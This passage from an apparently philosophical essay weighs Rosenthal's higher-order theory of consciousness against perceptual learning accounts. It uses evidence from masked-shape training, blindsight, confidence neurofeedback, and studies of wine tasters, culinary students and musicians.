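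When a listener has reason to hear a chord both as a whole and as separate notes, Goldstone's principle does not predict which they will hear. Schyns and Rodet's experiment suggests that a student who began by building chords from single notes might continue to hear the notes, while someone who grew up with the chord in songs might hear only the whole. This effect need not be permanent, since Schyns and Gregory Murphy found in an earlier experiment that people who had learned a whole first could still learn its parts later.

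Experimenters could adapt Goldstone's test to chords. Listeners would have to distinguish the dominant seventh from chords that differ from it by one note, such as B flat instead of B or F sharp instead of F. If they responded faster than they could by detecting the four notes independently, this would be some evidence that they heard the chord as a unit.

But notes that sound together also interact, and the chord may have a roughness that none of its notes has alone. A listener could recognize this roughness quickly without having joined four separately heard notes. Lightfoot and Shiffrin worried similarly about the corners formed where their lines met the frames, and they tested this by removing the frames. Removing the roughness while keeping the notes together is harder.

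Musicians also recognize a dominant seventh when its notes are in a different order, with B or D at the bottom instead of G. This goes beyond what Goldstone's participants learned, since they showed no sign of unitization when the order of the segments varied. A musician may have a separate unit for each common arrangement, or something more general, closer to a concept, that applies to all of them.

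### Whether the unit is a concept

People in Goldstone's experiments only had to press one key for ABCDE and another for its near misses. They didn't have to combine the unit with other concepts or use it in inference, as they could if it were a concept. The learning also seemed to depend on the five segments appearing in a fixed order, whereas someone with a concept of them could think of them in a different order. If Welham and Wills are right, people can even form units while only rating how attractive a picture is.

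The case for calling the unit a concept is stronger for musicians. A musician who hears a dominant seventh can combine it with other concepts, by thinking that this one is louder than the last, or draw an inference from it, by concluding that the piece is about to return to C. If these thoughts use the same representation the musician uses to hear the chord, as Berger and Rosenthal's account of perception would suggest, the unit passes both tests. The musician could think of the chord as "another one of those" without having a name for it.

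However, the musician's thoughts may use a separate concept that hearing the unit brings to mind. A listener who has heard the sequence thousands of times might also expect a chord of C out of habit, without inferring that it will come.

An experimenter could distinguish inference from habit by playing the chord and telling listeners that, in the next piece, a minor chord will follow "every one of those". Listeners who can use the chord in inference should expect the minor chord the first time, while those who have only learned to hear the chord as a unit would have to hear the new sequence several times before they expected it.

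Goldstone's account suggests that concepts are built from units. In *Believing Is Seeing*, he describes the concept *gerbil* as built from perceptual features such as "furry" and "small", and argues that learning a concept can change which features people perceive. His computer model of this process learns detectors for parts or whole figures and uses their output to categorize pictures. On this view, people can acquire a detector without being able to use it in inference, although having it may make the corresponding concept easier to learn. This account fits the experiments better than the view that every unit is already a concept.

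If some units are concepts, defenders of the perceptual learning account can't say that training changes perception without involving concepts. But having a concept of a chord or a doodle does not by itself give someone a higher-order thought, such as "I am hearing a dominant seventh."

Rosenthal could reply that the musician can now easily form this thought. Even a novice has the concept of hearing something, and a musician who also has the concept *dominant seventh* can combine the two. Unitization might therefore supply the concept a novice lacks. But on Rosenthal's theory the musician must actually have the thought when the chord sounds, not just be able to form it.

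Rosenthal's claim that mental qualities stay the same is easier to reconcile with unitization than with differentiation. A person could learn to recognize ABCDE faster without becoming able to tell apart any figures they couldn't before, so their range of mental qualities would stay the same. Rosenthal could say that the chord sounds like one thing because the musician has a new thought about hearing it. A perceptual learning theorist would say that the musician's hearing now represents the four notes as one thing, and that this is enough to explain the change.

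## When finer discrimination becomes a different experience

If the chord sounds different just because the musician's hearing now represents it as one thing, then a change in what someone perceives must be enough to change their experience. Research on perceptual learning gives no reason by itself to believe this. It explains how practice changes thresholds, weights and units, but all of these might in principle change while someone's experience stayed the same. To compete with Rosenthal's theory, defenders of the perceptual learning account have to add a theory of consciousness on which a change in perception is enough to change experience.

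Definitions of perceptual learning can't settle whether finer discrimination changes experience. Goldstone and others define it by performance, while Connolly and Prettyman require a change in experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perceptual learning also describes Zoe Jenkin's broader definition, which includes changes in what a perception represents, in its format, or in how it connects with action. If a drinker learns to pick the odd glass out of three but still insists that all three taste alike, none of these definitions helps establish whether she is right.

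### Adding a first-order theory

Byrne arrives at a suitable theory by criticising Rosenthal's. Rosenthal argues that "red" has two meanings, one for the colour of a tomato and one for a property of the experience of seeing it. He points out that people speak of red experiences and red afterimages, though neither is red in the way a tomato is. Byrne replies that "red experience" is a philosopher's idiom, and no more evidence of a special kind of red than "red tape" is. "Red afterimage" is ordinary English, but people who use it are describing a patch they seem to see on the wall, not their experience of it. They can also say that the patch is exactly the same shade as a tomato, which would sound odd if "red" meant one thing for the patch and another for the tomato.

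On Rosenthal's theory, anyone who consciously sees red has a thought about the mental quality of red. Byrne argues that if people thought about these qualities so often, they would have words for them. He says they have no such words, and concludes that there are no mental qualities. But people might think about these qualities without having separate words for them. For example, someone could think of the mental quality of red as whatever lets them pick out red things.

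Byrne keeps three of Rosenthal's ideas: that a perceptual state is conscious because the person in it is conscious of something, that the person is conscious of qualities, and that those qualities can exist when nobody is conscious of them. Rosenthal takes the qualities to belong to the mental state, but Byrne takes them to belong to things in the world, since a tomato stays red in a closed refrigerator. This leads Byrne to a theory Fred Dretske once held, on which conscious states are states we are conscious "with", not states we are conscious "of". Seeing a barn, for example, is conscious because it makes the person aware of the barn.

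The perceptual learning account needs Dretske's premise that becoming aware of a new quality of something is enough to change conscious experience. On his theory, a taster's conscious experience changes when they begin to perceive the vanilla in a wine, even if they have no thought about tasting vanilla.

Other first-order theorists add conditions for consciousness. Tye holds that the new perception must also be poised to affect beliefs and desires. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that a perception is conscious only if attention makes it available to working memory, which keeps information in mind for a few seconds. On Prinz's theory, attentional weighting could therefore make a drinker conscious of a taste of tannin that they had previously perceived unconsciously. On Dretske's theory, the drinker was conscious of the tannin as soon as they perceived it, and attention could only make that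 perception clearer or more detailed.

### What Rosenthal can accept

Rosenthal can accept nearly all the research on perceptual learning, because his theory holds that finer discrimination brings new mental qualities. Byrne thinks a drinker's experience changes as soon as they perceive a new difference between two wines, but Rosenthal thinks it changes only if the drinker's awareness of their own taste states also registers the difference.

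A higher-order theorist doesn't have to side with Rosenthal here. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), distinguish "full-content" theories from "lean" ones. On a full-content theory such as Rosenthal's, the higher-order state has to represent the sensory content again, so any differences between sensory states that it leaves out may affect behaviour but not experience. On a lean theory, the higher-order state only marks a sensory state as reliable enough to become conscious, and the sensory state determines what the experience is like.

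A lean theorist can therefore explain the wine student's report much as Byrne does. Practice refines the taste states, the higher-order mechanism makes them conscious as before, and the wine tastes different without any new concept. So if perceptual learning explains what tasters report, Rosenthal's argument from wine fails, but higher-order theories in general could still be true.

### Discriminating more than one notices

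Rosenthal's position depends on awareness being coarser than discrimination. Some of his best evidence comes from people who consciously see a stimulus but seem to use more information about it than they are aware of.

One example is an experiment by the philosopher Diana Raffman, which Rosenthal describes. Raffman showed people neighbouring patches from a series of colours. Some pairs were identical, and in others the wavelength increased by less than people can consciously notice. When someone judged two patches to be the same, a disc appeared, and they adjusted its colour to match both. Their settings followed the patches' wavelengths more or less systematically, even for pairs they had called the same. Rosenthal infers that the participants' mental qualities differed in ways they were not aware of.

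This evidence favours Rosenthal's view over a first-order theory only if the settings differ between neighbouring patches that look the same. In a long enough series, patches far apart look plainly different, so a first-order theorist would also expect the settings to change from one end to the other.

Even that might not be enough, because a single comparison is less sensitive than the average of many matches. Suppose two neighbouring patches produce average responses of 10 and 10.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Chance variation will often hide the difference in any one comparison. But if people match each patch 100 times, the two average settings should differ by about 0.5, with a standard error of only about 0.14. The averages could then reveal a difference that people missed in single comparisons, even if each match followed exactly how the patch consciously looked at that moment.

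A 2020 experiment by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it compares what people report about an image with what they can guess. According to Rosenthal, the researchers flashed images for less than a thousandth of a second and found durations at which people could consciously detect an image but not consciously identify it. When required to choose an answer, the same people identified the image well above chance. Amerio and colleagues reported similar findings in 2024 with vernier offsets, in which two lines are slightly misaligned.

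People can tell very similar hues apart side by side but not one after the other, perhaps because their memory of the first hue fades. Faded memory is a less convincing explanation of Beauny's results, because someone who had forgotten what they saw should also have been unable to guess it.

### Poor memory and cautious answers

First-order theorists have several other ways to explain a gap between what people can discriminate and what they report. Byrne, drawing on the philosopher Ian Phillips, suggests that people who deny seeing something may see it consciously but poorly and be cautious about saying so.

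Caution can have a large effect on how often people report seeing something. Suppose a blank screen produces an average internal response of 0 and a faint image produces an average of 1, both with a spread of 1, so that d′ is 1. Someone who says "I saw it" whenever the response is above 0.5 will report 69 per cent of the images, while someone who waits for a response above 2 will report only 16 per cent. Yet both will be right 76 per cent of the time when they have to choose which of two screens contained the image.

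Rosenthal can accept the calculation, since on his view more cautious people are conscious of less. Paying participants to mention every faint impression would not show which side is right, because both would expect more reports.

Researchers also disagree about how often the gap between awareness and accuracy occurs. *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* (2023) describes a reanalysis by Sandberg and colleagues of an experiment in which people named briefly flashed shapes and then rated their awareness, stated their confidence or placed a bet. When plotted against how long the shapes stayed on the screen, the awareness curve was shifted from the accuracy curve on all three scales. But Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, found that awareness ratings sometimes lag behind performance but agree with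 it in a substantial number of studies. The size of the gap seems to depend partly on how experimenters ask people about their awareness.

It also depends on how well participants understand the task. In a 2003 experiment by Vorberg and colleagues, people seemed unable to tell which way a briefly flashed arrow pointed, but it still affected how quickly they responded to a second arrow. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, point out that such people may see the arrow but not know how to use what they see, or may give up because the task feels hopeless. In their replication, they therefore gave six participants thorough practice, including easy trials on which everyone could see the first arrow clearly, and tested each person over several thousand trials.

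Three of the six participants showed evidence consistent with unconscious perception when the second arrow followed very quickly. With longer gaps, participants became better at reporting the first arrow's direction, which did not happen in the original experiment. The first arrow affected everyone's speed similarly, but their ability to report its direction varied widely.

The conclusion about unconscious perception depends on the test of awareness being at least as sensitive as the test of speed. But participants had to wait 600 milliseconds before reporting the first arrow's direction, whereas they responded to the second one immediately. Schwiedrzik (2011), discussing another study from Vorberg's group that used the same delay, suggests that people may be briefly aware of a stimulus and forget it before they answer, a possibility the 2026 study does not rule out.

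A different reply is that the brain can process a stimulus without the person perceiving it, so a correct guess does not show that a mental quality is present. Rosenthal objects that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could also explain conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would have no role in explaining it. This does not follow. Drivers sometimes brake by reflex, but that does not show that consciously seeing a child never makes anyone brake. Defenders of the reply still need a way to tell perceiving from mere processing without assuming that perceiving is conscious. Otherwise, first-order theorists could dismiss any evidence of unconscious perception.

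### Four possible results of training

A trainee's discrimination may improve or stay the same, and so may their reported experience, which gives four possible results. The accounts explain them as follows.

| Discrimination | Reported experience | Higher-order account | Perceptual learning with a first-order theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Changes | Awareness has registered the new mental qualities | The taster is now conscious of more differences in the wine |
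| Improves | Stays the same | Awareness is still coarser than the taste states | The reports missed a change in experience, or the improvement was not in conscious perception |
| Stays the same | Changes | New thoughts describe the same taste states differently | The test missed a change in perception, or only the reports changed |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The student has no new thoughts about tasting | Practice has not changed perception |

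Both accounts can easily explain cases where discrimination and experience change together or where neither changes. Most wine courses probably change them together, which is one reason the courses have not settled the dispute. But it would count against the higher-order account if a student had clearly learned to apply a new concept to their own tasting and still noticed no difference.

If a taster discriminates better but reports no change in experience, that is a problem mainly for Dretske's theory. Tye and Prinz can say that the taster perceives the new difference but that it is not yet available to belief or attention. Dretske's defenders have to argue that the report is mistaken or that the taster does not really perceive the difference.

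A change in experience without any change in discrimination would give Rosenthal's explanation the most support, if experimenters had also ruled out attentional weighting and unitization. Even then, Tye could attribute the change to the taste state's new effects on belief. Experimenters could test between the two explanations by teaching one group to apply a new concept only to the wine and another to apply it to their own tasting. Only Rosenthal has a reason to expect the second group's experience to change more. The two lessons would be hard to keep separate, because "oaky" can describe either the wine or the experience of tasting it.

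One version of the first-order account also allows experience to change without a change in discrimination. Fleming and Shea describe a "whole-structure" hypothesis that what an experience is like depends on all the other experiences the person could have. They compare it to the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents the user's position relative to everything else on the map. If the hypothesis is true, a student who learned to distinguish a dozen red wines might find that a familiar Riesling tasted different, even though it produced exactly the same taste state as before.

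Fleming and Shea think that first-order and lean higher-order theories can accommodate this more easily than Rosenthal's theory, which would require a higher-order thought to represent the whole structure. The closest evidence they cite is a study in which Song and colleagues used training to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field. Afterwards, the apparent distance between other, untrained points also changed. But the training may have altered the brain's responses to those points too, as pulling on one part of a rubber sheet moves the rest. To test the whole-structure hypothesis, experimenters would have to change the structure and then reproduce exactly the same local response.

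### Confidence as a stand-in for experience

Since experimenters can't observe experience directly, many measure confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their errors, and researchers can express it on the same scale as d′.

Suppose a taster's d′ is 1.0 both before and after a course, so they pick the stronger of two glasses 76 per cent of the time. If their confidence reflected all the information behind these choices, their metacognitive sensitivity would also be 1.0. Suppose it is actually 0.5 before the course, so they are often sure of wrong answers and doubtful about right ones. Afterwards it is 0.9, and their confidence is nearly as good a guide as it could be to whether they are right.

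| | d′ | Metacognitive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After the course | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A supporter of Rosenthal could say that the taste states stayed the same while the taster became aware of them in finer detail. But the taster may only have become a better judge of their own performance. For instance, a taster can learn that their slow answers tend to be wrong, and so be less confident after a slow answer without the wine tasting any different.

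People can also have vivid experiences without accurate confidence. In Schwiedrzik's experiments on briefly flashed shapes, people sometimes gave the wrong answer about a shape they rated as clearly visible. If these were illusions, the experience was vivid and the confidence misplaced. A course that gave a taster more such illusions would change what tasting was like for them and lower their metacognitive sensitivity.

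Training does not always improve metacognitive sensitivity. Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016), in *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, trained people to judge visual motion. Participants became more sensitive to the motion and more confident in their answers, but their confidence did not track whether they were right any better than before. A rise in confidence during training therefore does not by itself show that people have become more finely aware of what they perceive.

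### Learning to see a masked shape

Few experiments have tracked performance and visibility together during training. In one, published in 2011 by Schwiedrzik, Wolf Singer and Lucia Melloni, 22 people judged whether a shape that flashed for 10 milliseconds was a square or a diamond. A star-shaped mask then appeared closely around where the shape had been, which made the shape hard to see. The experimenters adjusted the timing so that each person began at chance. After each answer, people rated the shape's visibility from 1 ("no experience") to 4 ("clear experience").

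Over five days and 3,000 trials, d′ rose by an average of 0.66. Visibility ratings rose too, especially for correct answers. In an earlier, similar experiment, one woman trained for 24 sessions. Eight months later, she still discriminated the shapes better than she had at the start, and her visibility ratings for correct answers were still higher. So the change can last long enough to count as perceptual learning by any usual definition.

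In the first session, participants were right on 57 per cent of the trials on which they reported no experience of the shape. In later sessions, they did no better than chance on such trials. Rosenthal could say that the participants used unconscious information at first and then became aware of it. But they may also have learned to use the scale. A beginner might rate a faint impression 1 and later rate the same kind of impression 2, so that only unseen shapes remained in the lowest category.

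At the end, the experimenters moved the shape from the upper left of the screen to the lower left. Sensitivity fell back to about its level before training, but the visibility ratings stayed higher. At the shortest timings, the share of shapes that people rated as clearly visible was still 8 percentage points above its starting level. If the ratings are accurate, experience changed and discrimination didn't, which is the case that favours Rosenthal.

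A greater readiness to give high ratings could explain why ratings were higher after training. Schwiedrzik argues against this explanation on the grounds that it would have erased the difference between people's ratings for right and wrong answers, but if everyone added half a point to every rating, the difference would stay the same. Before training, people rated correct trials 0.37 points higher than incorrect ones on average, and at the new position they rated them 0.34 points higher. The estimated chance that a correct trial would get a higher rating than an incorrect one was 59 per cent both times. The ratings at the new position were therefore higher but no more informative, as expected if people had become readier to give high ratings.

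Another possibility is that masked shapes always looked clearer at the lower position, which the experimenters did not test before training. A group that took the same tests without training would help to rule this out.

Rosenthal can still count the result in his favour, because on his view greater readiness to report seeing is greater awareness. But the participants didn't need a new concept, since they already understood "square", "diamond" and "clear experience". They did practise applying "clear experience" to their own seeing 3,000 times, and this may be why the ratings rose. Experimenters could test this by having one group rate visibility throughout training and another only judge the shapes. If both groups improved equally at the task but only the first came to find the shapes clearer, thinking about one's own experience would seem to have an effect that practice at discrimination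 lacks.

Schwiedrzik mentions a different higher-order explanation, proposed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Lau suggests that people gradually learn how strong their internal responses tend to be with and without a stimulus, and that this determines when they take themselves to be seeing something. Training could then change sensitivity, awareness or both. This explains how visibility could rise at a position where discrimination had not improved, but the proposal allows every combination of these changes, so observing any one of them gives it little support. The learning Lau describes also has little in common with learning the word "tannic".

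### Better performance without better awareness

Other experiments have found the reverse, with discrimination improving but not awareness. Schwiedrzik cites a 2007 study by Szczepanowski and Pessoa in which people became better at recognizing fearful faces masked by a second face, with no significant change in how aware of them they were. Schwiedrzik notes that in Watanabe's work on motion too weak to notice, practice also improved performance but not awareness.

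In *Attention and Specificity in Unconscious Perceptual Learning* (Carmel and Carrasco, 2013), participants practised over seven sessions with textures they didn't see. The textures appeared to one eye while a rapidly changing display in front of the other eye suppressed them from awareness. Participants later became better at discriminating such textures, at both attended and unattended positions. Higher-order theorists can easily explain all these results, since they expect sensory states to change without awareness. Defenders of Dretske's theory have to argue either that the participants consciously saw more than they reported, or that the brain processed the faces and textures without the participants perceiving them.

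Damage to the primary visual cortex can produce a more lasting gap between discrimination and awareness. People with blindsight can respond correctly to things in the blind part of their visual field while denying that they see them. One patient, known as GY, could tell the direction of both slow and fast movement there but reported being aware only of the fast movement.

Schwiedrzik cites a 2006 study by Sahraie and colleagues as evidence that people with blindsight can become more aware of stimuli through practice, apparently without being told which answers are right. If blindsight is unconscious perception, as Rosenthal thinks, practice may make patients aware of what they already perceived. If it is very poor conscious vision, as Phillips thinks, practice may improve that vision until patients are willing to report it. Rosenthal would expect that some patients who discriminated well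 before training could become aware of the stimuli without discriminating them any better. On Phillips's view, if these patients reported more awareness, it should be because their vision had improved or because they had only become less cautious about reporting it.

### Changing confidence directly

In all these studies, practice could have changed both sensory states and later judgments. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) tried to change only the judgments by rewarding particular patterns of brain activity.

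The researchers first scanned 17 people who were judging whether a cloud of dots moved left or right and rating their confidence from 1 to 4. They trained a computer program to recognize which patterns of activity, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, went with high and low confidence. Ten of these people then returned for feedback training. They saw moving dots and tried to enlarge a disc by changing their brain activity in any way they could, earning more money for a larger disc. The training had two parts, each lasting two days and held about a week apart. In one part the disc grew when their activity resembled the high-confidence pattern, and in the other when it resembled the low-confidence pattern. Half the participants did the high-confidence part first, and half did the low-confidence part first. When asked later which part had come first, the participants could only guess.

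Confidence rose after nine of the ten high-confidence sessions and fell after seven of the ten low-confidence ones. The increase in the first week was about 0.4 points on the four-point scale, and much of the change seemed to remain a week later. Accuracy did not change. The evidence was weaker for the fall than for the rise, and the sample of ten people was small.

When Shibata and colleagues trained early visual cortex, the effect was roughly the opposite. The training improved perception of one orientation without affecting others, according to the review *Neurofeedback* (2024). The two experiments suggest that sensitivity and confidence depend on partly different processes. This makes it more plausible that training could change how people regard their own perceptions without changing the perceptions themselves.

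But Cortese and colleagues asked their participants how sure they were, not how clearly the dots seemed to move. Someone can become surer of their answers without seeing anything differently, for example by learning that their guesses are usually right. On a first-order theory, the participants' experience of the dots could have stayed the same. The result would support Rosenthal's theory only if their greater confidence was partly a change in their awareness of seeing the movement. To find out, experimenters could repeat the feedback training and ask people to match the apparent clarity of the dots to a second display. A change in their matches would be better evidence of a change in experience than a change in their confidence ratings, although the training might only have changed how they decide what counts as a match.

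## What studies of wine, odour and music experts show

Laboratory training lasts days or weeks, whereas a sommelier may have practised for decades. If training changes how wine tastes, the effect should be largest in experts like sommeliers. But the cause of any difference is hard to identify, because a working sommelier has tasted thousands of wines, learned a vocabulary for them, and chosen the job, perhaps because of a talent for it.

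### Who becomes an expert

Caissie, Riquier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Representational and sensory cues as drivers of individual differences* that most research on wine tasters compares experts with novices. Their examples include a 1990 study by Solomon, one of several to find that experts have better-defined categories of words for wine. Such comparisons can show that experts do better than novices, but not that training is the reason.

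Croijmans, Speed and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine*, give some grounds for worry that experts' perceptual abilities may precede their training. The inherited ability to taste a bitter substance called PROP is more common among wine experts than in the general population. Musical expertise is strongly heritable, and some genetic variants predict musical aptitude, so a violinist may have had a fine ear before the first lesson.

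Studies that follow students through a course avoid much of this problem because they compare each student with the same person months earlier. But people who enrol in a wine course may be those who would improve fastest, and only random assignment would rule that out.

### Detection thresholds

A detection threshold is the weakest concentration of a substance that a person can reliably detect. Parr, White and Heatherbell (2004), in *Exploring the nature of wine expertise*, measured thresholds for butanol, an alcohol, in 14 wine experts and 14 novices. Participants sniffed a bottle of diluted butanol and a bottle of water and said which was which. They began with the weakest solution and moved to stronger ones, each three times as strong as the one before, until they were right four times in a row.

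On average, the experts could detect butanol after 9.57 threefold dilutions and the novices after 9.07, which is not a significant difference. An experiment the same researchers published in 2002 also found no difference. But the 2004 study was too small to establish that the groups were equal. Given how much people varied within each group, the results are compatible with experts being anywhere from about 4 times less sensitive than novices to about 12 times more sensitive.

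Equal butanol detection thresholds in experts and novices would count against the idea that people become wine experts because they were born with a more sensitive sense of smell, but not against perceptual learning. Perceptual learning is often specific to what people have practised, and wine experts do not practise smelling butanol.

Thresholds also change for reasons unrelated to training. *The plasticity of olfactory learning in culinary students and matched controls* describes smell tests that 24 culinary students and 28 controls took a year apart. The controls' threshold scores fell from 7.23 to 5.42, meaning they had become less sensitive, though they had done no particular smell training. Without a control group, researchers could have mistaken a change of that size in the students for an effect of their course.

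### Discrimination

The culinary students also got better at telling odours apart over the same year. This is the right kind of evidence for the perceptual learning account, because the researchers followed the same people through their training. Quality-space theory also implies that the students' mental qualities became finer. But trainee cooks smell ingredients and talk about them all day, so the study can't show whether smelling or talking caused the improvement.

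Research on colour suggests that words contribute little to discrimination. In the comments under Food and Wine Aesthetics' *Does Wine Knowledge Make Wine Taste Better?* (2012), Jonathan Cohen reports that artists, designers and colour scientists are no better than other people at comparing two colours directly. He reports the same of people whose language has more colour words, although the extra words help them remember colours. If smell is like colour, a wine vocabulary should improve a student's memory for wines more than their ability to tell two wines apart.

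Training may improve people's ability to distinguish smells more than their ability to distinguish colours. Everyone with normal sight practises distinguishing colours from infancy, so a designer may have little left to gain, but few people practise distinguishing smells.

### Recognition memory

Parr and colleagues tested how well wine experts and novices remembered odours, using 27 compounds found in wine, including clove oil and a vanilla aroma. Participants first smelled 18 of them, naming nine and rating the other nine for pleasantness, without knowing that a memory test would follow. Ten minutes later they smelled all 27 and said which ones they had smelled before. The experts distinguished old odours from new ones more accurately than the novices did, but were no better at naming them.

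Parr and colleagues concluded that experts remember odours through perceptual skill, perhaps an ability to imagine smells, rather than through words. However, both groups remembered an odour better if they had tried to name it than if they had rated its pleasantness, which is evidence against this conclusion. Croijmans (2018), in *Wine expertise shapes olfactory language and cognition*, also objects that the experts' advantage was statistically significant only for the odours they had named.

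Croijmans compared naming with silent smelling. Twenty-four experts (vinologists, sommeliers or wine producers) and 24 novices smelled 24 odours and tried to memorize them. Half of each group named each odour, and half only smelled it for three seconds. Ten minutes later everyone smelled those odours again along with 24 new ones. The 48 odours were 16 wines, 16 aromas found in wine, such as cork and honey, and 16 common smells, such as bleach and peanut butter.

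The experts remembered the wines better than the novices did, but they were no better at remembering the wine aromas or the common smells. Naming the odours did not affect either group's memory, and experts who named the wines more accurately did not remember them better.

Each person's memory score for wine (d′) depended on only eight old and eight new wines. Someone who recognizes six old wines and mistakes three new ones for old scores 0.87 by Croijmans's formula, and recognizing one more old wine would raise the score to 1.25. A sample of 48 people is small for scores this coarse. The experts' advantage was significant when Croijmans analysed the wines alone, but a direct test of whether it was larger for wines than for other odours was inconclusive.

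In 2021 Croijmans and three colleagues published this experiment with a second one, in which participants did a verbal task that made it hard to name the odours silently. The experts remembered wines just as well with this task as without it. By contrast, a verbal task did affect memory for colour in a study from 2000 that Croijmans describes. English speakers remembered colours better when the colours had different names, but not if they had to read words aloud while memorizing them.

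These results favour perceptual learning over any account on which experts remember wines by their names. They are less of a problem for Rosenthal, whose theory allows concepts without names. The experiments also measured memory for wines, not what it was like to taste them. Croijmans counted a wine as correctly named if the participant gave its colour, grape or country, so a participant could score a point by saying "white", which is little evidence of whether they have the concept *tannic*.

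The experiments also do not show that the experts could have acquired their memory without words. Croijmans told PsyPost (*Wine experts' improved odor memory is independent of their ability to name*, 2021) that it is hard to imagine training without language. His thesis describes how language might help early on. Features that are easy to describe attract more attention, and with enough attention people may become better at perceiving them, even when they no longer use the words. In that case, vocabulary would matter during a course, but a memory test given to experts years later would not reveal its role.

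Parr's experts had an advantage with single compounds, but Croijmans's experts had none with similar aromas from a kit. Several of Parr's participants made wine or studied its chemistry, so they may have smelled isolated compounds more often than sommeliers do. Both samples were small, so the difference in results may also be due to chance.

Researchers don't know how far the advantage extends within wine. Croijmans wonders whether an expert on German Riesling would still be better than a novice at remembering Californian Pinot Noir. The answer would help to decide between the two accounts. Someone with the concept *more acidic than* can apply it to any wine, but perceptual learning often fails to transfer to unfamiliar stimuli. If the advantage shrank sharply with unfamiliar wines, that would suggest that the expert's skill depends on the flavours they have practised with.

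### Naming

Croijmans's participants named every odour during the memory test, and half of them had already named some of the odours ten minutes earlier. He could therefore measure how often they were right and how often they gave an odour the same name twice.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Wines named correctly | 45% | 30% |
| Wine aromas named correctly | 27% | 20% |
| Common smells named correctly | 28% | 25% |
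| Same name both times, wines | 28% | 8% |
| Same name both times, wine aromas | 64% | 38% |
| Same name both times, common smells | 51% | 41% |

The experts were reliably more accurate than the novices only with wines. They were more consistent with both wines and wine aromas, which fits an expertise limited to wine. But even the experts gave the same wine the same name only 28 per cent of the time. If the names expressed the concepts in the experts' higher-order thoughts, Rosenthal would have to say that most of the wines tasted different to them ten minutes later. The experts probably chose different words for much the same taste, so words are a poor guide to those concepts.

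Training seems to improve naming quickly. Decanter's *Why scientists are studying sommeliers' brains* reports that 25 sommelier students were better than 29 untrained people at identifying common wine aromas within about two months of starting their education. Both accounts can explain this, because the students might have learned to perceive the aromas more distinctly or learned what to call them.

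Some of what experts say about a wine may not describe anything they perceive at that moment. *Demystifying wine tasting* (Parr, 2018) reviews evidence that people can pick out only two or three components of a mixture of odours and tastes, and that experienced perfumers do no better. A taster who lists pear, peach, lychee, orange zest and clove probably did not perceive all five at once. The taster may have found them one at a time over several sips, which would fit an account based on attention.

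The taster may instead have recognized the type of wine and filled in the rest from memory. In a study Parr describes, Brochet and Dubourdieu analysed the tasting notes of four well-known critics. Each critic's vocabulary divided into groups that mostly matched red and white wines, and the groups differed from critic to critic. They concluded that critics compare each new wine with a remembered ideal of its type. To that extent the judgment-only explanation is right about what experts write, though it may still be wrong about their experience of tasting.

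Vocabulary also seems to matter for agreement among experts. Caissie and colleagues had Bordeaux professionals rate 20 red wines in repeated sessions. The best predictors of agreement about a wine's quality were age, vocabulary, vividness of wine imagery, and agreement when judging by smell alone. However, only 22 of the 62 tasters attended every session. Tasters who share a vocabulary might also agree because they learned the same standards of quality, whether or not the wines taste the same to them.

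### Imagery

A 2020 study by Croijmans and colleagues comes closer to reported experience. They asked 66 wine experts and 66 novices of similar age to imagine scenes such as a tasting that opens with a Sauvignon Blanc. Participants rated how vividly they imagined the wine's colour, smell and taste, from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as the real thing).

Novices imagined the colour of wine more vividly than its taste or smell, while experts imagined all three about equally vividly. The experts' vividness scores for the smell of wine averaged 3.84, and the novices' averaged 3.17. For everyday smells, such as that of a worn shirt, the groups were nearly equal, at 3.80 and 3.68.

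The researchers then followed students on a Dutch course for professional wine tasters. During its first six months, the students tasted an estimated 600 to 800 wines and took weekly theory classes. Twenty students and 37 controls completed the questionnaires early in the course and again six months later. The students' average score for imagining wine rose from 3.50 to 3.86, while the controls' average went from 3.16 to 3.08. The students did not improve in imagining everyday odours.

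This is the best evidence that a wine course changes more than performance, because the students reported on their own minds and the researchers had measured them beforehand. However, the students seemed somewhat ahead of the controls at the start, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and 12 of the original 32 students did not complete the second questionnaire. Croijmans and colleagues argue that a general tendency to give higher ratings would have raised the scores for everyday odours too. But people who have studied wine for six months may expect to be good at imagining wine in particular, and rate themselves accordingly.

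Imagining a wine is also different from tasting one. A higher-order theorist could say that the students had learned concepts that let them be aware of their imagery in more detail, while a perceptual learning theorist could say that tasting had sharpened the representations that imagery draws on. Croijmans and colleagues mention a third possibility, that thinking of a shiraz comes to activate associations such as "bold", "Australia" and "vanilla". They accept that their study cannot distinguish perceptual learning from richer associations.

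The students had all passed introductory wine courses. They averaged 13.7 out of 15 on a quiz about wine, and their scores did not reliably change. Their imagery still became more vivid, so the facts on the quiz cannot explain the improvement. New tasting concepts, which the quiz did not measure, might explain it.

### Pitch and musical sounds

Studies of musicians also show an advantage limited to the domain they trained in. In studies that Croijmans and colleagues cite, musicians were quicker than other people to judge, by imagining the sounds, which of two instruments sounded more like a third, and chefs were quicker at the same task with fruit smells. Musical training was also associated with better imagery for pitch and everyday sounds, but not for visible objects. These differences, too, may have existed before the training.

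A training study on pitch avoids that problem and bears more directly on whether words can change perception. Croijmans's thesis describes an experiment by Dolscheid and colleagues (2013) with Dutch speakers, who call tones "high" or "low", and Farsi speakers, who call them "thin" or "thick". Participants heard a tone and reproduced it while looking at a line. Farsi speakers produced a lower tone when the line was thick, and Dutch speakers produced a higher tone when the line was near the top of the screen. The line's height did not affect the Farsi speakers, and its thickness did not affect the Dutch speakers.

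The researchers then taught Dutch speakers to describe tones as thick or thin. Afterwards, they too produced lower tones when they saw thick lines. Learning a new way to talk about pitch had changed their performance on a task that did not require them to describe anything.

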